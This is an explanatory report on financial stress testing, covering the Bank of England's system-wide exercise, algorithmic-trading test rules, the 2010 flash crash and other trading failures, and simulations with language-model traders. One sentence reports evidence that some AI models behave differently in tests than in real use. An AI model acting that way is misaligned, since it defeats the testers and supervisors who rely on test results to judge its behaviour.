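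The same test also helped compare banks. All 19 faced the same scenario and supervisors, so an error that exaggerated every bank's losses would have changed the total more than the ranking. But a ranking reflects only what the test measures. Dexia finished its own test with about twice the required capital ratio, well above other banks that outlived it. That test measured banks' ability to absorb losses, but Dexia failed for lack of funding.

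None of these tests supported a claim that failures were rarer than a stated rate, but people made that claim anyway. As Frame and colleagues recount, a 2002 paper by Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors, published by Fannie Mae, concluded that if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac met OFHEO's standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". The companies then met it 24 times in a row. OFHEO used the same default model and the same path of house prices each time, on portfolios that changed only gradually, so the passes were far from 24 independent trials, and a mistake in the model affected all of them.

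None of the tests showed that a bank was safe. In June 2026, the Federal Reserve announced that large banks were "well positioned to weather a severe recession". Its evidence was that, if its models were right, 32 banks would stay above the minimum capital requirement in one hypothetical recession with falling interest rates.

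## The Bank of England's system-wide exercise: asking firms how they would react to one another

When a supervisor tests banks one at a time, it fixes the path of prices in advance. The banks' answers never change the scenario, so the test leaves out endogenous responses. If bond prices fall 10% in the scenario, they fall 10% whether the banks keep their bonds or all sell in the same week. Twenty banks can each report that they would sell £5bn of bonds at the scenario's price, even if nobody would buy the combined £100bn at that price.

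In the final report on its system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) says that the "dash for cash" at the start of the Covid pandemic in 2020 and the autumn 2022 crisis in gilts (British government bonds) showed the need for a different kind of test. Before the gilt crisis, many pension schemes had invested through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use borrowed money to hedge the schemes' future payments. When gilt prices fell, the funds had to hand over more collateral, so they sold gilts, which lowered prices again. LDI and pension funds sold about £38bn of gilts in three weeks.

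### Two rounds of questions

The Bank launched the exercise in June 2023 with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and asset managers. It also included clearing houses, which stand between the buyer and seller in a trade and take on the risk that either fails to pay. The participants accounted for over 60% of turnover in the gilt market and managed over 90% of leveraged LDI investments. Bank staff also spoke to about 20 other firms, such as rating agencies and pension consultants.

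In the scenario, a sudden geopolitical crisis hits markets for ten business days. Gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in 2022. The extra yield on sterling investment-grade corporate bonds rises by 1.3 points, about as much as in 2020. A mid-sized hedge fund defaults, and rating agencies downgrade the UK by one notch. The Bank gave the firms price paths for about 40 market variables and a day-by-day story that left them unsure how long the market stress would last.

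In the first round, the non-banks worked out day by day how the shock would affect them, what they would do and why. The banks described how they would treat their non-bank clients and how many bonds they would buy from them. All participants estimated the *margin* they would pay to or receive from one another. Margin is collateral that one party to a trade gives the other. Variation margin covers price changes that have already happened, and initial margin covers further losses that could follow a default.

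The Bank then added up the answers, scaled them to the size of each market and checked the totals against its own model. It also compared each group's planned actions with what the other groups expected it to do.

For the second round, the Bank made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' first-round answers, including the effects of their selling. Corporate bond prices fell further, and short-term loans and the derivatives that firms use for hedging became harder to get. Regulators met the participants, told them where their expectations of one another seemed wrong, and asked whether they would now act differently.

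### How a gilt shock reached corporate bonds

The non-banks faced margin calls of about £94bn, of which £92bn fell on pension schemes, LDI funds and insurers. They met most of their immediate needs by pledging securities instead of selling them. But the LDI funds then asked pension schemes for £16.5bn to rebuild their collateral reserves quickly. Many schemes raised the money by selling corporate bonds or withdrawing from funds that held them, often under instructions agreed in advance that took little account of price.

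The banks were willing to hold about £4bn of these bonds, and five of them provided 85% of that capacity. About £3bn of sell orders had no buyer. When the Bank lowered prices in the second round, some insurers and pension schemes bought, but about £2bn of sell orders remained unfilled. Other investors expected to buy after weeks or months. They needed time to study the issuers, and some would have had to borrow or sell other bonds first.

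This result supports the claim that a failure is possible, although it differed from the 2022 failure. The Bank of England found no evidence that falling corporate bond prices would force many more sales. Most of the selling was a response to the original shock, and the market seized up because buyers were slow. A tester who looked only for a spiral of falling prices and forced sales would have missed this failure.

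The gilt market held up in the exercise. Non-banks sold about £4.7bn of gilts, and banks and hedge funds bought roughly as much. The Bank attributes much of the improvement since 2022 to reforms. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds now hold enough collateral to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points, more than twice the rise in the scenario. Comparing the £4.7bn with the £38bn sold in 2022 does not isolate the effect of the collateral rule, because the pension liabilities hedged through LDI also fell, from about £1.4 trillion at the end of 2021 to £600bn two years later.

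The Bank made a cleaner comparison by changing one condition at a time. Gilt sales in the main scenario reached 70% of the amount banks would take on before widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. If the markets for hedging interest rates had deteriorated severely, the same sales would have reached 130% of that amount. Even in the main scenario, another £0.5bn of long-dated gilts would have exhausted the banks' remaining appetite.

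### The loans that banks would have refused

The most useful finding concerned *repo*, a short-term loan secured on bonds. A fund that needs cash but wants to keep its gilts can hand them to a bank for cash and buy them back later. More than half of the fund managers in the exercise counted on extra repo to meet at least some urgent cash needs. According to the banks' answers, over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more.

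The banks would have renewed almost all their existing repo but increased lending to fewer than 20% of their participating non-bank clients. They had enough money, and drew £20bn from the Bank's lending facilities during the scenario, but after a hedge fund defaulted they worried about which clients might default next. They also tightened the terms on existing loans. Many doubled the *haircut*, the gap between the value of the bonds and the size of the loan. If the haircut on £100m of gilts rises from 2% to 4%, a fund can borrow £96m instead of £98m and must find the other £2m elsewhere.

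The refusals did little direct damage in this scenario because the funds asked for small amounts and had other sources of cash. With smaller reserves, some funds might have had to sell bonds at bad prices. Investors who wanted to borrow to buy cheap gilts would also have had trouble, leaving fewer buyers to steady the market.

Neither side could have found the mismatch in its own stress test. A fund that treats extra repo as available cash will pass its test, and so will a bank that refuses to lend more. *The SWES*, a speech about the results (Foulger, 2024), describes how individually rational behaviour can combine to create risk. The Bank had both sets of answers, so it could see that the funds planned to borrow money the banks did not plan to lend. It published only combined results, which let it report the mismatch without showing any firm its rivals' plans.

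A second mismatch involved initial margin. The typical clearing house member expected an increase nine times as large as the clearing house projected. Members had mostly extrapolated from recent crises. The clearing houses' models already included data from those crises, so the new scenario raised their requirements by less than 5%. Overestimating margin is fairly safe, but the same methods could produce underestimates after a long calm period.

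The Bank supported proposals for clearing houses to disclose more about their models and improve the simulators they offer to members. With a good simulator, a member can run the clearing house's calculation on its own portfolio instead of guessing the result. A sealed vendor model would similarly let a firm run a counterpart agent.

Firms did predict one another well when written rules determined what happened, as with variation margin or the agreements between LDI managers and pension schemes. But predictable behaviour can still be harmful. Many pension schemes had similar lists of assets to sell first, so they would have sold the same things at the same time.

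### How far a small error spreads

All these results depend on what firms said they would do. According to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*, the Bank launched the first round in November 2023 and summarised the answers in June 2024. Firms' staff therefore had more time to think than they would in a ten-day crisis. The Bank acknowledged that bankers might be more cautious about buying bonds in a real crisis. Firms also generally left IT failures and overloaded suppliers out of their figures.

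The feedback formula, *T* = *s* / (1 − *nb*), shows how much such errors can matter. Suppose five firms' answers imply a *b* of 0.15 each. A 2% shock should then produce a total fall of 8%. If each firm in fact sells a fifth more than it said, *b* is 0.18, *nb* is 0.9, and the total fall is 20%. If each sells a fifth less, the total fall is 5%.

The same error matters much less when the feedback is weak. With a *b* of 0.06, a fifth more selling increases the fall only from about 2.9% to 3.1%. For small errors, the percentage error in *T* is the percentage error in *b* multiplied by *nb* / (1 − *nb*). That multiplier is about 0.4 when *nb* is 0.3, 3 when it is 0.75 and 9 when it is 0.9. Interviews are therefore least reliable for the markets closest to a spiral, which regulators have most reason to worry about.

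Stopping after two rounds makes it harder to tell a dangerous market from a milder one:

| Rounds of answers included | Fall if *b* is 0.15 | Fall if *b* is 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the 2% shock | 2% | 2% |
| One | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Two | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Ten | 7.7% | 13.7% |
| Unlimited | 8% | 20% |

A careful tester could estimate the rest. The second round of selling is 75% as large as the first round in the first market and 90% as large in the second market, so the formula gives final falls of 8% and 20%. But this assumes that firms keep reacting in the same proportion. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, an LDI fund pledged collateral through the first two rounds and ran out in the third.

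The Bank also had to estimate how firms outside the exercise would behave, and it called its treatment of the other pension schemes a key judgement. Its sample leaned towards large institutions, and most banks said they would prioritise larger and preferred clients if they had to cut lending. Smaller funds may therefore find repo harder to get than the results suggest.

The results were also soon out of date. In October 2023, the exercise's starting date, hedge funds lent more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. By November 2024 they were net borrowers of about £50bn. The Bank of England estimated that if banks cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10% in a similar shock, the funds might sell up to another £5bn of gilts. That would more than double the sales in the exercise and exhaust the banks' willingness to buy. The finding that the gilt market could cope was therefore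 already in doubt when the Bank published it. In its November 2026 report on financial stability, the Bank noted that hedge funds' net repo borrowing had declined somewhat since July.

The exercise used one scenario and one starting date, so it could not show how often such failures happen, and the Bank did not claim that it could. The Bank also did not call the system safe. It presented the results as hypothetical and did not test whether any individual firm would survive.

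### Models that replace answers with rules

An exercise like this takes a lot of work, so the Bank plans to build simulations it can run itself on newer data. Academic researchers have already built such models. *Foundations of System-Wide Financial Stress Testing with Heterogeneous Institutions* (2020), by Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues, models a financial system using five components: institutions, the contracts between them, markets, the constraints on each institution, and behaviour. The modeller applies a shock, uses rules to work out who must sell or stop lending, calculates the new prices and repeats the process.

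For example, a bank with £100bn of assets and £6bn of capital might want to keep its capital at 6% of assets. A £1bn loss leaves it with £5bn of capital and £99bn of assets, a ratio of about 5.1%. To get back to 6%, the bank has to shrink to about £83bn by selling nearly £16bn of assets and using the money to repay debt. Those sales lower prices, which causes losses at other banks that hold the same assets, and some of them may have to sell too. But if the bank is willing to let its ratio fall to 5%, it doesn't have to sell anything.

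Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues applied their model to the European financial system. They found that the same results from tests of individual banks could occur in either a stable or an unstable system, depending on how strongly the system amplified shocks. The outcome also depended heavily on banks' willingness to use their spare capital. Regulators who ignored interactions within the system could badly underestimate how much spare capital banks needed.

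A modeller can run such models for any number of rounds, or change one rule and compare the results. Their weakness is that someone has to choose the rules. The Bank of England brought in real firms partly because complex behaviour under stress is hard to model. In a model with the plausible rule that banks lend whenever they have enough cash and capital, banks would have made the repo loans that the real banks said they would refuse.

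### When the respondent is an AI agent

A tester can run an AI agent instead of asking its owner what it would do. The tester shows the agent a 2% fall, records how much it sells, lowers the price to match and repeats until the selling stops, even if that takes more than two rounds. The tester can also start with falls of 4% or 10% to see whether *b* changes, and repeat each run to see how much the agent's decisions vary. Breeden argued in June 2026 that AI makes multi-round exercises more important and should change how central banks carry them out. She also raised the possibility of a "digital twin" of the financial system, in which authorities could simulate interactions between participants.

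But the version a tester runs may not be the version a firm deploys, because the vendor may have updated the model or the firm may have changed the agent's instructions, data or trading limits. The Bank could see from its repo market data that hedge funds had changed their positions, but a change in how an agent would behave in a crisis might not appear in any data until someone ran the agent again. Testers would therefore need to record the exact version and settings, and the firm would need to repeat the test after important changes, which is possible only if vendors disclose their updates.

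Even a perfect copy of an agent would leave out the firm's staff, who might switch the agent off halfway through a crash or override its limits to keep it trading. The tester would still have to ask them what they would do, and their answers would have the same weaknesses as those in the Bank's exercise. Breeden also mentioned evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations.

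Firms may struggle to predict how one another's agents will behave, even though the agents are software. The rules that firms predicted well were written down, and their counterparties knew them. An agent built on a large language model has no complete written list of how it will respond to each event. A regulator could ask each firm to predict how the other agents would behave before running them together. If a fund's agent relied on buyers that withdrew under stress, comparing the predictions with the results would expose the same kind of mismatch as with the repo loans.

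### Private markets, and perhaps AI next

The Bank of England launched its second system-wide exercise in December 2025. It covers private equity, in which funds buy companies that are mostly not listed on a stock exchange, and private credit, in which funds lend to companies directly. According to the Bank, companies backed by private equity account for about 10% of UK private sector jobs, but private markets have barely been tested by a long downturn since growing to their current size.

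The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) has much the same format, with 46 firms taking part voluntarily, but its scenario lasts five years instead of ten days. UK output shrinks by 4%, the Bank's interest rate reaches 7%, and British shares fall by 35%. After the first round, the Bank will give combined feedback on how the others acted to participants, who can then revise their answers. Private assets have no continuous market price, so the Bank will look for cases where lenders, investors and fund managers expect different valuations in a crisis. It plans to publish its final report in 2027.

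AI appears in this exercise only as a source of economic trouble. Claims Journal reported in October 2026 that the scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI's development. Citing people familiar with the discussions, it also reported that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but that the Bank had not decided. If the Bank chose AI and kept the interview format, it would have to ask firms how the agents they had bought would react, but few firms in its own survey said they understood such systems in depth.

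## Trading algorithms: a testing duty that already exists

Since January 2018, EU and UK rules have required firms to test their trading algorithms before using them, and to establish some of the algorithms' effects on the market as well as on the firm. Supervisors have therefore had years to see how firms handle these requirements.

The rules cover *algorithmic trading*, in which a computer decides at least one feature of an order, such as its price, size or timing, with little or no human involvement. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision in the EU, counts trading as algorithmic even if a trader approves every order, as long as a computer chose some of its terms (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). An AI agent that places trades therefore already falls under the testing duty. The duty doesn't extend to agents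 that only make payments, because the rules concern trading in shares, bonds, derivatives and other financial instruments.

### What a firm must do

The main text for firms is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, its testing methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and complies with the law and the rules of each *trading venue* (an exchange or similar platform). They must also ensure that the algorithm "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions", keeps working when markets are under stress, and can be switched off. A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch.

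The firm runs a *conformance test* to check that its algorithm interacts correctly with the venue's *matching logic*, the procedure that pairs buyers with sellers, and processes the venue's data properly. The test could reveal, for example, that the algorithm misreads the message confirming a completed order and sends the order again. But it doesn't check whether the trades are sensible, so an algorithm that sent correctly formatted orders to sell everything the firm owns would pass.

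For most of the other tests, the firm must use an environment separate from its live trading systems. It can build one or use one supplied by a venue, a vendor or the broker that gives it market access. The firm remains responsible for the tests wherever they take place. To keep the first deployment cautious, the firm must also set advance limits on the number of instruments the algorithm may trade, the number of venues it may use, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it may build up.

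Once a year, the firm reviews all its algorithms and controls. Its risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors check it and senior management approves it. The review includes stress tests, in which the firm runs its systems at twice the peak message count and twice the peak trading volume of the previous six months.

These stress tests measure whether a firm's trading systems can handle the message volume, so they have little in common with bank stress tests. An algorithm could process double the peak number of messages without a fault and still sell just as heavily into a falling market. The six-month window also makes the test easiest after a calm period. If the calm peak was 40 million messages, the firm tests for 80 million, but a crisis that triples the peak would bring 120 million.

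### What a venue must do

Exchanges have matching duties under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). They must make their members pass conformance tests and supply the facilities for them. Their own systems must be able to handle twice the highest number of messages per second in the previous five years, compared with the six-month period used for firms. In their stress tests, exchanges must look for scenarios in which their systems would break down.

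The venue has a weaker role in testing for disorderly trading. It must require each member to certify that it has tested its algorithms and to explain how. It must also offer a testing environment, but members need not use it. The venue does not have to check the results or whether the tests were adequate. It could therefore collect a certificate from every member without anyone having run two members' algorithms together.

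The venue can provide either a simulator that reproduces the live market as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions, or a set of *testing symbols*, which are made-up securities that members can practise trading. Testing symbols alone satisfy the rule, but a member using them may find that no one else is trading.

### A claim about the market from a test of one algorithm

Whether an algorithm contributes to disorder depends on what other algorithms do, and the firm testing it doesn't have those other algorithms. The firm can leave them out of the test, imitate them or replay old market data. A replay has the same defect as a bank stress test with a fixed path of prices, because the algorithm's sales can't move the recorded price.

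When ESMA (2021) consulted firms about the rules, some replied that venues' test environments were suitable only for checking connections, testing simple algorithms and running some stress tests. Many wanted more realistic conditions, such as enough buyers and sellers to trade with and open sessions for testing. One asked venues to go beyond replaying old data and let firms' algorithms interact with one another. Others said that outside suppliers' intellectual property rights can prevent a firm from seeing the code and data it needs for a proper test.

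They disagreed about who should build something better. Venues argued that only the firm could judge whether its algorithm was sound, while firms argued that venues were best placed to simulate their own markets. Each side has a point. An algorithm often trades on several venues at once, so one exchange's simulator would miss part of its behaviour, but no firm can reproduce how all its rivals trade on an exchange.

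The rules also do not define disorderly trading. ESMA had proposed a definition, along with guidance that tests should detect whether an algorithm amplifies price movements that have no real economic cause. Most respondents opposed the definition, arguing that markets differ too much and that this wording added nothing. ESMA dropped it and proposed instead to specify outcomes, such as no contribution to excess volatility, and let firms decide how to test for them. It left this change to a later revision of the rules.

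Without a definition, the test has no pass mark. In the earlier example of a selling spiral, one agent trading alone barely deepened the fall. An algorithm with that result is harmless if it is the only one of its kind in the market but dangerous if there are six, and the firm may not know how many there are.

Taken literally, the duty requires firms to show that an algorithm will never contribute to disorder, which is close to claiming that it is safe. The tests can support more modest claims. A firm can run the old and new versions of an algorithm through the same recorded crises to learn which performs better on those price paths. If the new version sells everything at the first bad price, the firm has found a possible failure. But recorded prices don't react to the algorithm's trades, so the firm still won't know what would happen if they did.

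### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented example of this gap comes from the United States and predates the European rules. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, recovered quickly and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American securities and futures, investigated together, and their staff released the findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

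Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 pm, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the investor's algorithm, which sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

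Tying sales to volume normally helps avoid moving the price, because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These trades raised the volume, so the selling algorithm sold faster, even though few buyers remained who would hold the contracts for long.

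The loop is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and that fast traders resell each contract from the selling algorithm *k* times. Once the pace settles, the total volume per minute, *V*, is

*V* = 10,000 + (1 + *k*) × 0.09*V*

which gives

*V* = 10,000 / (1 − 0.09(1 + *k*))

The baseline and the values of *k* below are invented, but the 9% and the 75,000 contracts are real.

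| Times each contract is resold (*k*) | Total volume per minute | Algorithm's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 21,739 | 1,957 | 38 minutes |
| 8 | 52,632 | 4,737 | 16 minutes |

In every row, the same investors want to trade the same 10,000 contracts. Only the reselling changes, and it makes the algorithm sell almost five times as fast. If *k* were above about 10, the pace would never settle.

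The real algorithm finished in about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the same investor took more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, using both manual trading and algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume. This suggests that the earlier method was better, but market conditions differed between the two days, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design.

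By 2:45:28 pm, the E-Mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes, and an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in it for five seconds. The price then began to recover. In a separate crisis, individual shares lost most of their buyers. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading because of the unusual price moves, and staff were deciding whether to continue. So few buyers remained that some shares sold for a penny. According to the official findings, quoted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), one firm's withdrawal may do little harm, but many withdrawals at once can cause a liquidity crisis.

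Europe's later rules might not have prevented this. In a replay of an ordinary day, the selling algorithm's sales could not have raised the recorded volume, so it would have sold 9% of that volume, as its owner intended, and passed. The fast traders' algorithms would also have passed, since they were designed to buy, reach their limits and sell. A careful tester could still have discovered, without a rival's algorithm, that the selling algorithm would keep selling if the price dropped 5%. But the tester could not have worked out the size of the spiral without knowing how often other firms would resell the contracts.

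The official findings of 2010 were also incomplete. They did not mention Navinder Sarao, a British trader whom US authorities charged in 2015 with placing large orders that he intended to cancel. The authorities alleged that his orders had contributed to the imbalance in the E-Mini market that day, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. Economists still disagree about how much each participant contributed, so the volume loop may not be the whole explanation.

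### Two failures that one firm could have caught

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight had updated the software that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician had missed one of its eight servers. Old code on that server did not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* reports that the software sent more than 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders.

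Knight could have found this fault without a simulated market by checking that all eight servers ran the version it had tested, and then sending one order through each. A limit on orders would also have contained the damage. Knight sent about 19,000 orders for every customer order. If its system had stopped after 100 for each customer order, the total would have been about 21,000 instead of 4 million. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not connected to the system that sent orders and could not stop them when the firm reached its capital limits.

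The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. The European regulation now requires a control aimed at this kind of fault. After a set number of repeated executions, the firm's system must disable a trading strategy until a designated staff member turns it back on.

Such rules were in force on 2 May 2022, when a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The algorithm began selling it in portions, as designed, and had sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. Share prices in several European markets fell sharply for a few minutes, particularly in the Nordic countries.

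More tests of the algorithm would probably have made little difference, because it did what it was supposed to do with a huge order. Citigroup needed a limit on the total order size that the trader could not override. Instead, the trader could dismiss a pop-up window of warnings without reading them all. Even a very loose limit would have stopped the order, because the amount that got through was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended.

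The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it a further £33.9 million, partly for breaking PRA rules on algorithmic trading (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). This was the PRA's first enforcement action under those rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

Knight and Citigroup each had what it needed to find the fault inside its own firm, but the 2010 spiral arose from interactions between firms.

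### What supervisors found when they checked

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and most carried out the required conformance tests. They introduced algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely.

Their simulations were less consistent. Some firms used invented scenarios, others replayed past periods of stress, and some did both. Firms with better simulations added new crises to their test data soon after they happened. Other firms' tests were too simple or covered too few market conditions. The FCA's published findings do not describe any firm testing its algorithm against a competitor's.

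Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendor had developed them. This matters for AI agents because British financial firms already buy many of their most important AI systems from vendors. Relying on a vendor can make sense, because a vendor that sells the same agent to five firms can test five copies together, which its customers may be unable to do. But it can't do the same with a rival vendor's agents, and it has a commercial interest in the test results.

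The review led to limited formal action. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, shows that the regulator asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm has made or will make the necessary changes. The FCA also gave each of the ten firms individual feedback. As of September 2025, it had sent firms no further data requests.

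In the EU, the 2022 crash prompted ESMA and national supervisors to check firms' controls on outgoing orders in 2024. They found that most firms had such controls, but practices varied and were not always robust. ESMA followed up in 2026 with a briefing of detailed advice, some of which closely fits the Citigroup case. It advises firms to set "hard blocks" that a trader cannot override. It also advises that when an algorithm splits a large order, the firm should apply its limits to the original order and the running total as well as to each piece.

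The briefing also lists retraining or modifying a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that buys an algorithm should be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent and see enough of its data and test records to satisfy a supervisor. This is good advice for buyers of AI agents, but the briefing is not binding (ESMA, 2026).

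Supervisors check whether firms follow a process. Neither the FCA nor ESMA has reported how often algorithms that passed firms' tests later contributed to disorder, and a claim that such failures are rare would need that figure.

### Limits and trading halts

Defenders of the present rules can reply that tests do not have to catch everything, because limits and trading halts contain what they miss. A firm must have a *kill switch* that immediately cancels all its unexecuted orders, and an exchange must be able to cancel a member's orders in certain emergencies. Exchanges must also be able to halt or restrict trading automatically when prices move sharply. Such a halt, often called a *circuit breaker*, responds to the price, so it can work without anyone knowing which algorithms caused the price move or how they interact.

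The 2010 crash gives some support to this argument. The E-Mini recovered after the CME paused trading for five seconds. According to the official findings, the pause gave traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. In Europe, circuit breakers activated about 2,400 times in the second week of March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, and about 4,000 times in the third, compared with a long-term average of about 150 a week. National supervisors told ESMA that the halts had worked as they expected.

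Some of the firms that ESMA consulted cited the same period as evidence that their testing was good enough. That is hard to judge because exchanges halted trading a record number of times, which may have stopped badly tested algorithms before they could do much damage.

A firm that tests its own kill switch will not see what happens when many firms use theirs at once. A kill switch cancels the firm's unexecuted orders, both to buy and to sell, but does not reverse completed trades. One firm can do this safely, but if 20 do it at once, sellers may find no buyers, as happened with individual shares in 2010. The regulation requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly conditions. To say that it can, the firm must again make a claim about the whole market without knowing what the other firms will do.

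Limits on individual firms have a similar problem. Each firm sets its own limit according to its capital and appetite for risk, so several firms could stay well within their limits and still set off a spiral together. Only someone who can see all the firms could set a limit on the total.

Halts can also change behaviour before they take effect. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in a leading index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors who expected a closure had a reason to sell before it came. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the episode shows why a tester should include the halt in the simulation and observe how agents behave as prices approach the threshold. To do that, firms need to know how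 the halts work. ESMA supported more openness from venues in 2021, although EU rules let venues keep the exact thresholds private.

A halt on one venue may leave trading open on another. In 2010, the worst trades in individual shares took place after the E-Mini had resumed trading and begun to recover. Some firms told ESMA that exchanges should restart trading at the same time after a halt, but the exchanges objected that each market has its own dynamics and that linking them would be very costly.

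The doubts are greatest where there is no central exchange. In *over-the-counter* markets, which include most corporate bond trading, buyers and sellers deal directly with one another or through dealers. No single operator matches all the orders, so none can stop them all. Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, warned that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in such markets, even as AI could make trading in them faster and more automated. The Bank of England would need the cooperation of many dealers and trading platforms, or legal power over them, to apply the market-wide guardrails described in Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* to an over-the-counter market.

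Even a perfectly coordinated pause helps only if buyers can return while it lasts. A five-second pause was enough in the E-Mini market, but many of the investors who might have bought corporate bonds in the Bank's system-wide exercise needed weeks or months to do so.

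## Simulated markets of AI traders

In an *agent-based simulation*, the participants are programs that trade with one another, and their orders set the price. This can show how a simulated market reacts to a firm's agent, which replaying old prices cannot, and it doesn't rely on what firms' staff expect to do, as a supervisor's interviews do. Researchers have recently begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and many AI agents, as the traders. Their results conflict. In some experiments the AI traders copied the crowd less than people do, and in others they pushed prices far from an asset's true value or started a run on a healthy fund.

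### From orders to a price

The modeller gives each agent some cash, some shares and a strategy. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, writes the strategies in plain English. One agent is told to act as a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies. Others are momentum traders, which buy shares whose price has been rising, or market makers, which offer both to buy and to sell.

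In each round, the agents receive information such as recent prices and dividends, then place orders. In one example, the speculator expects a dividend of $1.40 and the interest rate is 5%, so it values the share at 1.40 / 0.05 = $28. The price is $29, and it offers to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.

Lopez-Lira's software then matches buyers with sellers through an *order book*, a list of unfilled offers like the one on a real exchange. Language models are too slow to trade in real time, so the software collects each round's orders, shuffles them and processes them together. No agent can gain by being faster, so this kind of simulation is a poor guide to crashes that unfold in seconds, like the one in May 2010.

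Some modellers use a formula instead of an order book. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use this one:

new price = old price + *δ* × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of agents

The number *δ* sets how strongly orders move the price. Suppose the price is $100, and 14 of 20 agents sell 10 shares each while the other six buy 10 each. Net sales are 80 shares, or 4 per agent. If *δ* is 0.25, the price falls by $1, and if *δ* is 1, it falls by $4. The agents then see the new price and decide again. An agent told to sell after a 3% fall would hold after the $1 fall but sell after the $4 fall, so the modeller's choice of *δ* could determine whether the market crashes.

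The formula also divides by the number of agents, so seven agents that each sell 10 shares lower the price no more than five would. This assumes that a market with more agents can absorb more orders. Ross and colleagues can use the formula to study what happens when AI agents replace other traders, but it cannot reproduce a spiral that starts only because two more agents have joined.

### Project Logos

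The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched Project Logos on 4 June 2026 through its Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks. Its partners are the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. According to the launch announcement, BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), they will build a simulated market and compare asset managers that follow fixed rules with asset managers that run on a language model.

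The researchers will study how the language-model managers interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints over time. They want to find the conditions that make the managers' decisions more or less alike. According to BIS's project poster, they will also examine behaviour under stress and explore ways to change it. They plan to deliver a proof of concept and a report covering the simulation's design, the experimental method and their observations. BIS lists the project as ongoing, and the partners did not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

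The rule-based managers serve as a baseline. If both kinds of manager sell heavily in the same scenario, the scenario may be the cause, but if only the language-model managers do, the models are the more likely cause. In the announcement, BIS did not name the models it would use or mention testing agents that firms have deployed. Logos is also about dividing portfolios, which is usually slower than trading, so its results may not apply to agents that trade within seconds.

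### Less copying than people

Some of the best evidence that AI traders may herd less than people comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee. They repeated a 2009 laboratory study of 32 financial professionals, using four language models instead of people. Each participant trades an asset whose value is either high or low. The participant receives a private signal, a hint about the value that may be wrong, and can see what earlier participants did.

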